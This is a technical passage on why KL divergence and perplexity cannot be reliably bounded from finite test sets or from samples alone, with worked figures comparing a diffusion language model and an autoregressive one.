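Suppose that one document in a million contains some feature, and that the model gives documents with this feature a total probability of $\delta$. Sorting all documents into those with the feature and those without cannot increase the divergence, so if $\varepsilon$ is the one-in-a-million frequency,

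$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\;\ge\;\varepsilon\log\frac{1}{\delta}-\log 2.$$

The right-hand side has no limit, because $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. With $\delta=e^{-10^9}$ it is about 999 nats. A test set of 1,000 documents has only a 0.1% chance of including one with the feature. The other 99.9% of test sets would look exactly as they would if the feature never occurred and the model fitted perfectly. Any procedure for computing an upper limit on the divergence that is correct 95% of the time for every pair of distributions would therefore have to return infinity nearly always.

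The model that never writes the letter Z has an infinite true perplexity, but a finite test set can miss this. If Z appeared only once in ten million tokens, a test set of a million tokens would contain no Z about 90% of the time, and the model would then get an ordinary perplexity.

Neural language models rarely face this problem, because the way they turn scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero. If a model's loss never exceeds 30 nats on any token, a bad prediction on one token in ten million adds at most 0.000003 nats per token to the average loss. A reasonably large test set then gives a reliable perplexity, provided its texts are varied enough to represent the source. But rare failures also barely change the average, so a model could, for instance, get every mention of an unusual drug interaction wrong without visibly changing its perplexity.

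For a model that provides only samples, even proving a large divergence is difficult. Suppose that a researcher has $n$ samples from such a model $q$, and compare it with the mixture

$$q'=\left(1-\frac1n\right)q+\frac1n\,p,$$

which draws from the real distribution once in $n$ times. By the mixture bound, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q')$ is at most $\log n$. Yet there is about a 37% chance that none of the $n$ samples from $q'$ came from the real distribution, in which case they look exactly like samples from $q$. A method that gives lower limits on the divergence, and is right at least 95% of the time whatever the distributions, must rarely report more than $\log n$ for $q'$. It can therefore report more than $\log n$ for $q$ at most about 14% of the time, however bad $q$ is.

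Without assumptions, a researcher with a million samples can prove a KL divergence of at most about $\log n = 13.8$ nats. The diffusion model with four-token blocks has an exact perplexity of 18.46, and the comparable autoregressive model has 17.54. Their log-perplexities differ by 0.051 nats per token, or about 51 nats over a text of 1,000 tokens, so the diffusion model must be at least that far from the real distribution. Proving this from samples alone would take about $10^{22}$ of them, but an ordinary test set is enough when both models' likelihoods are available.
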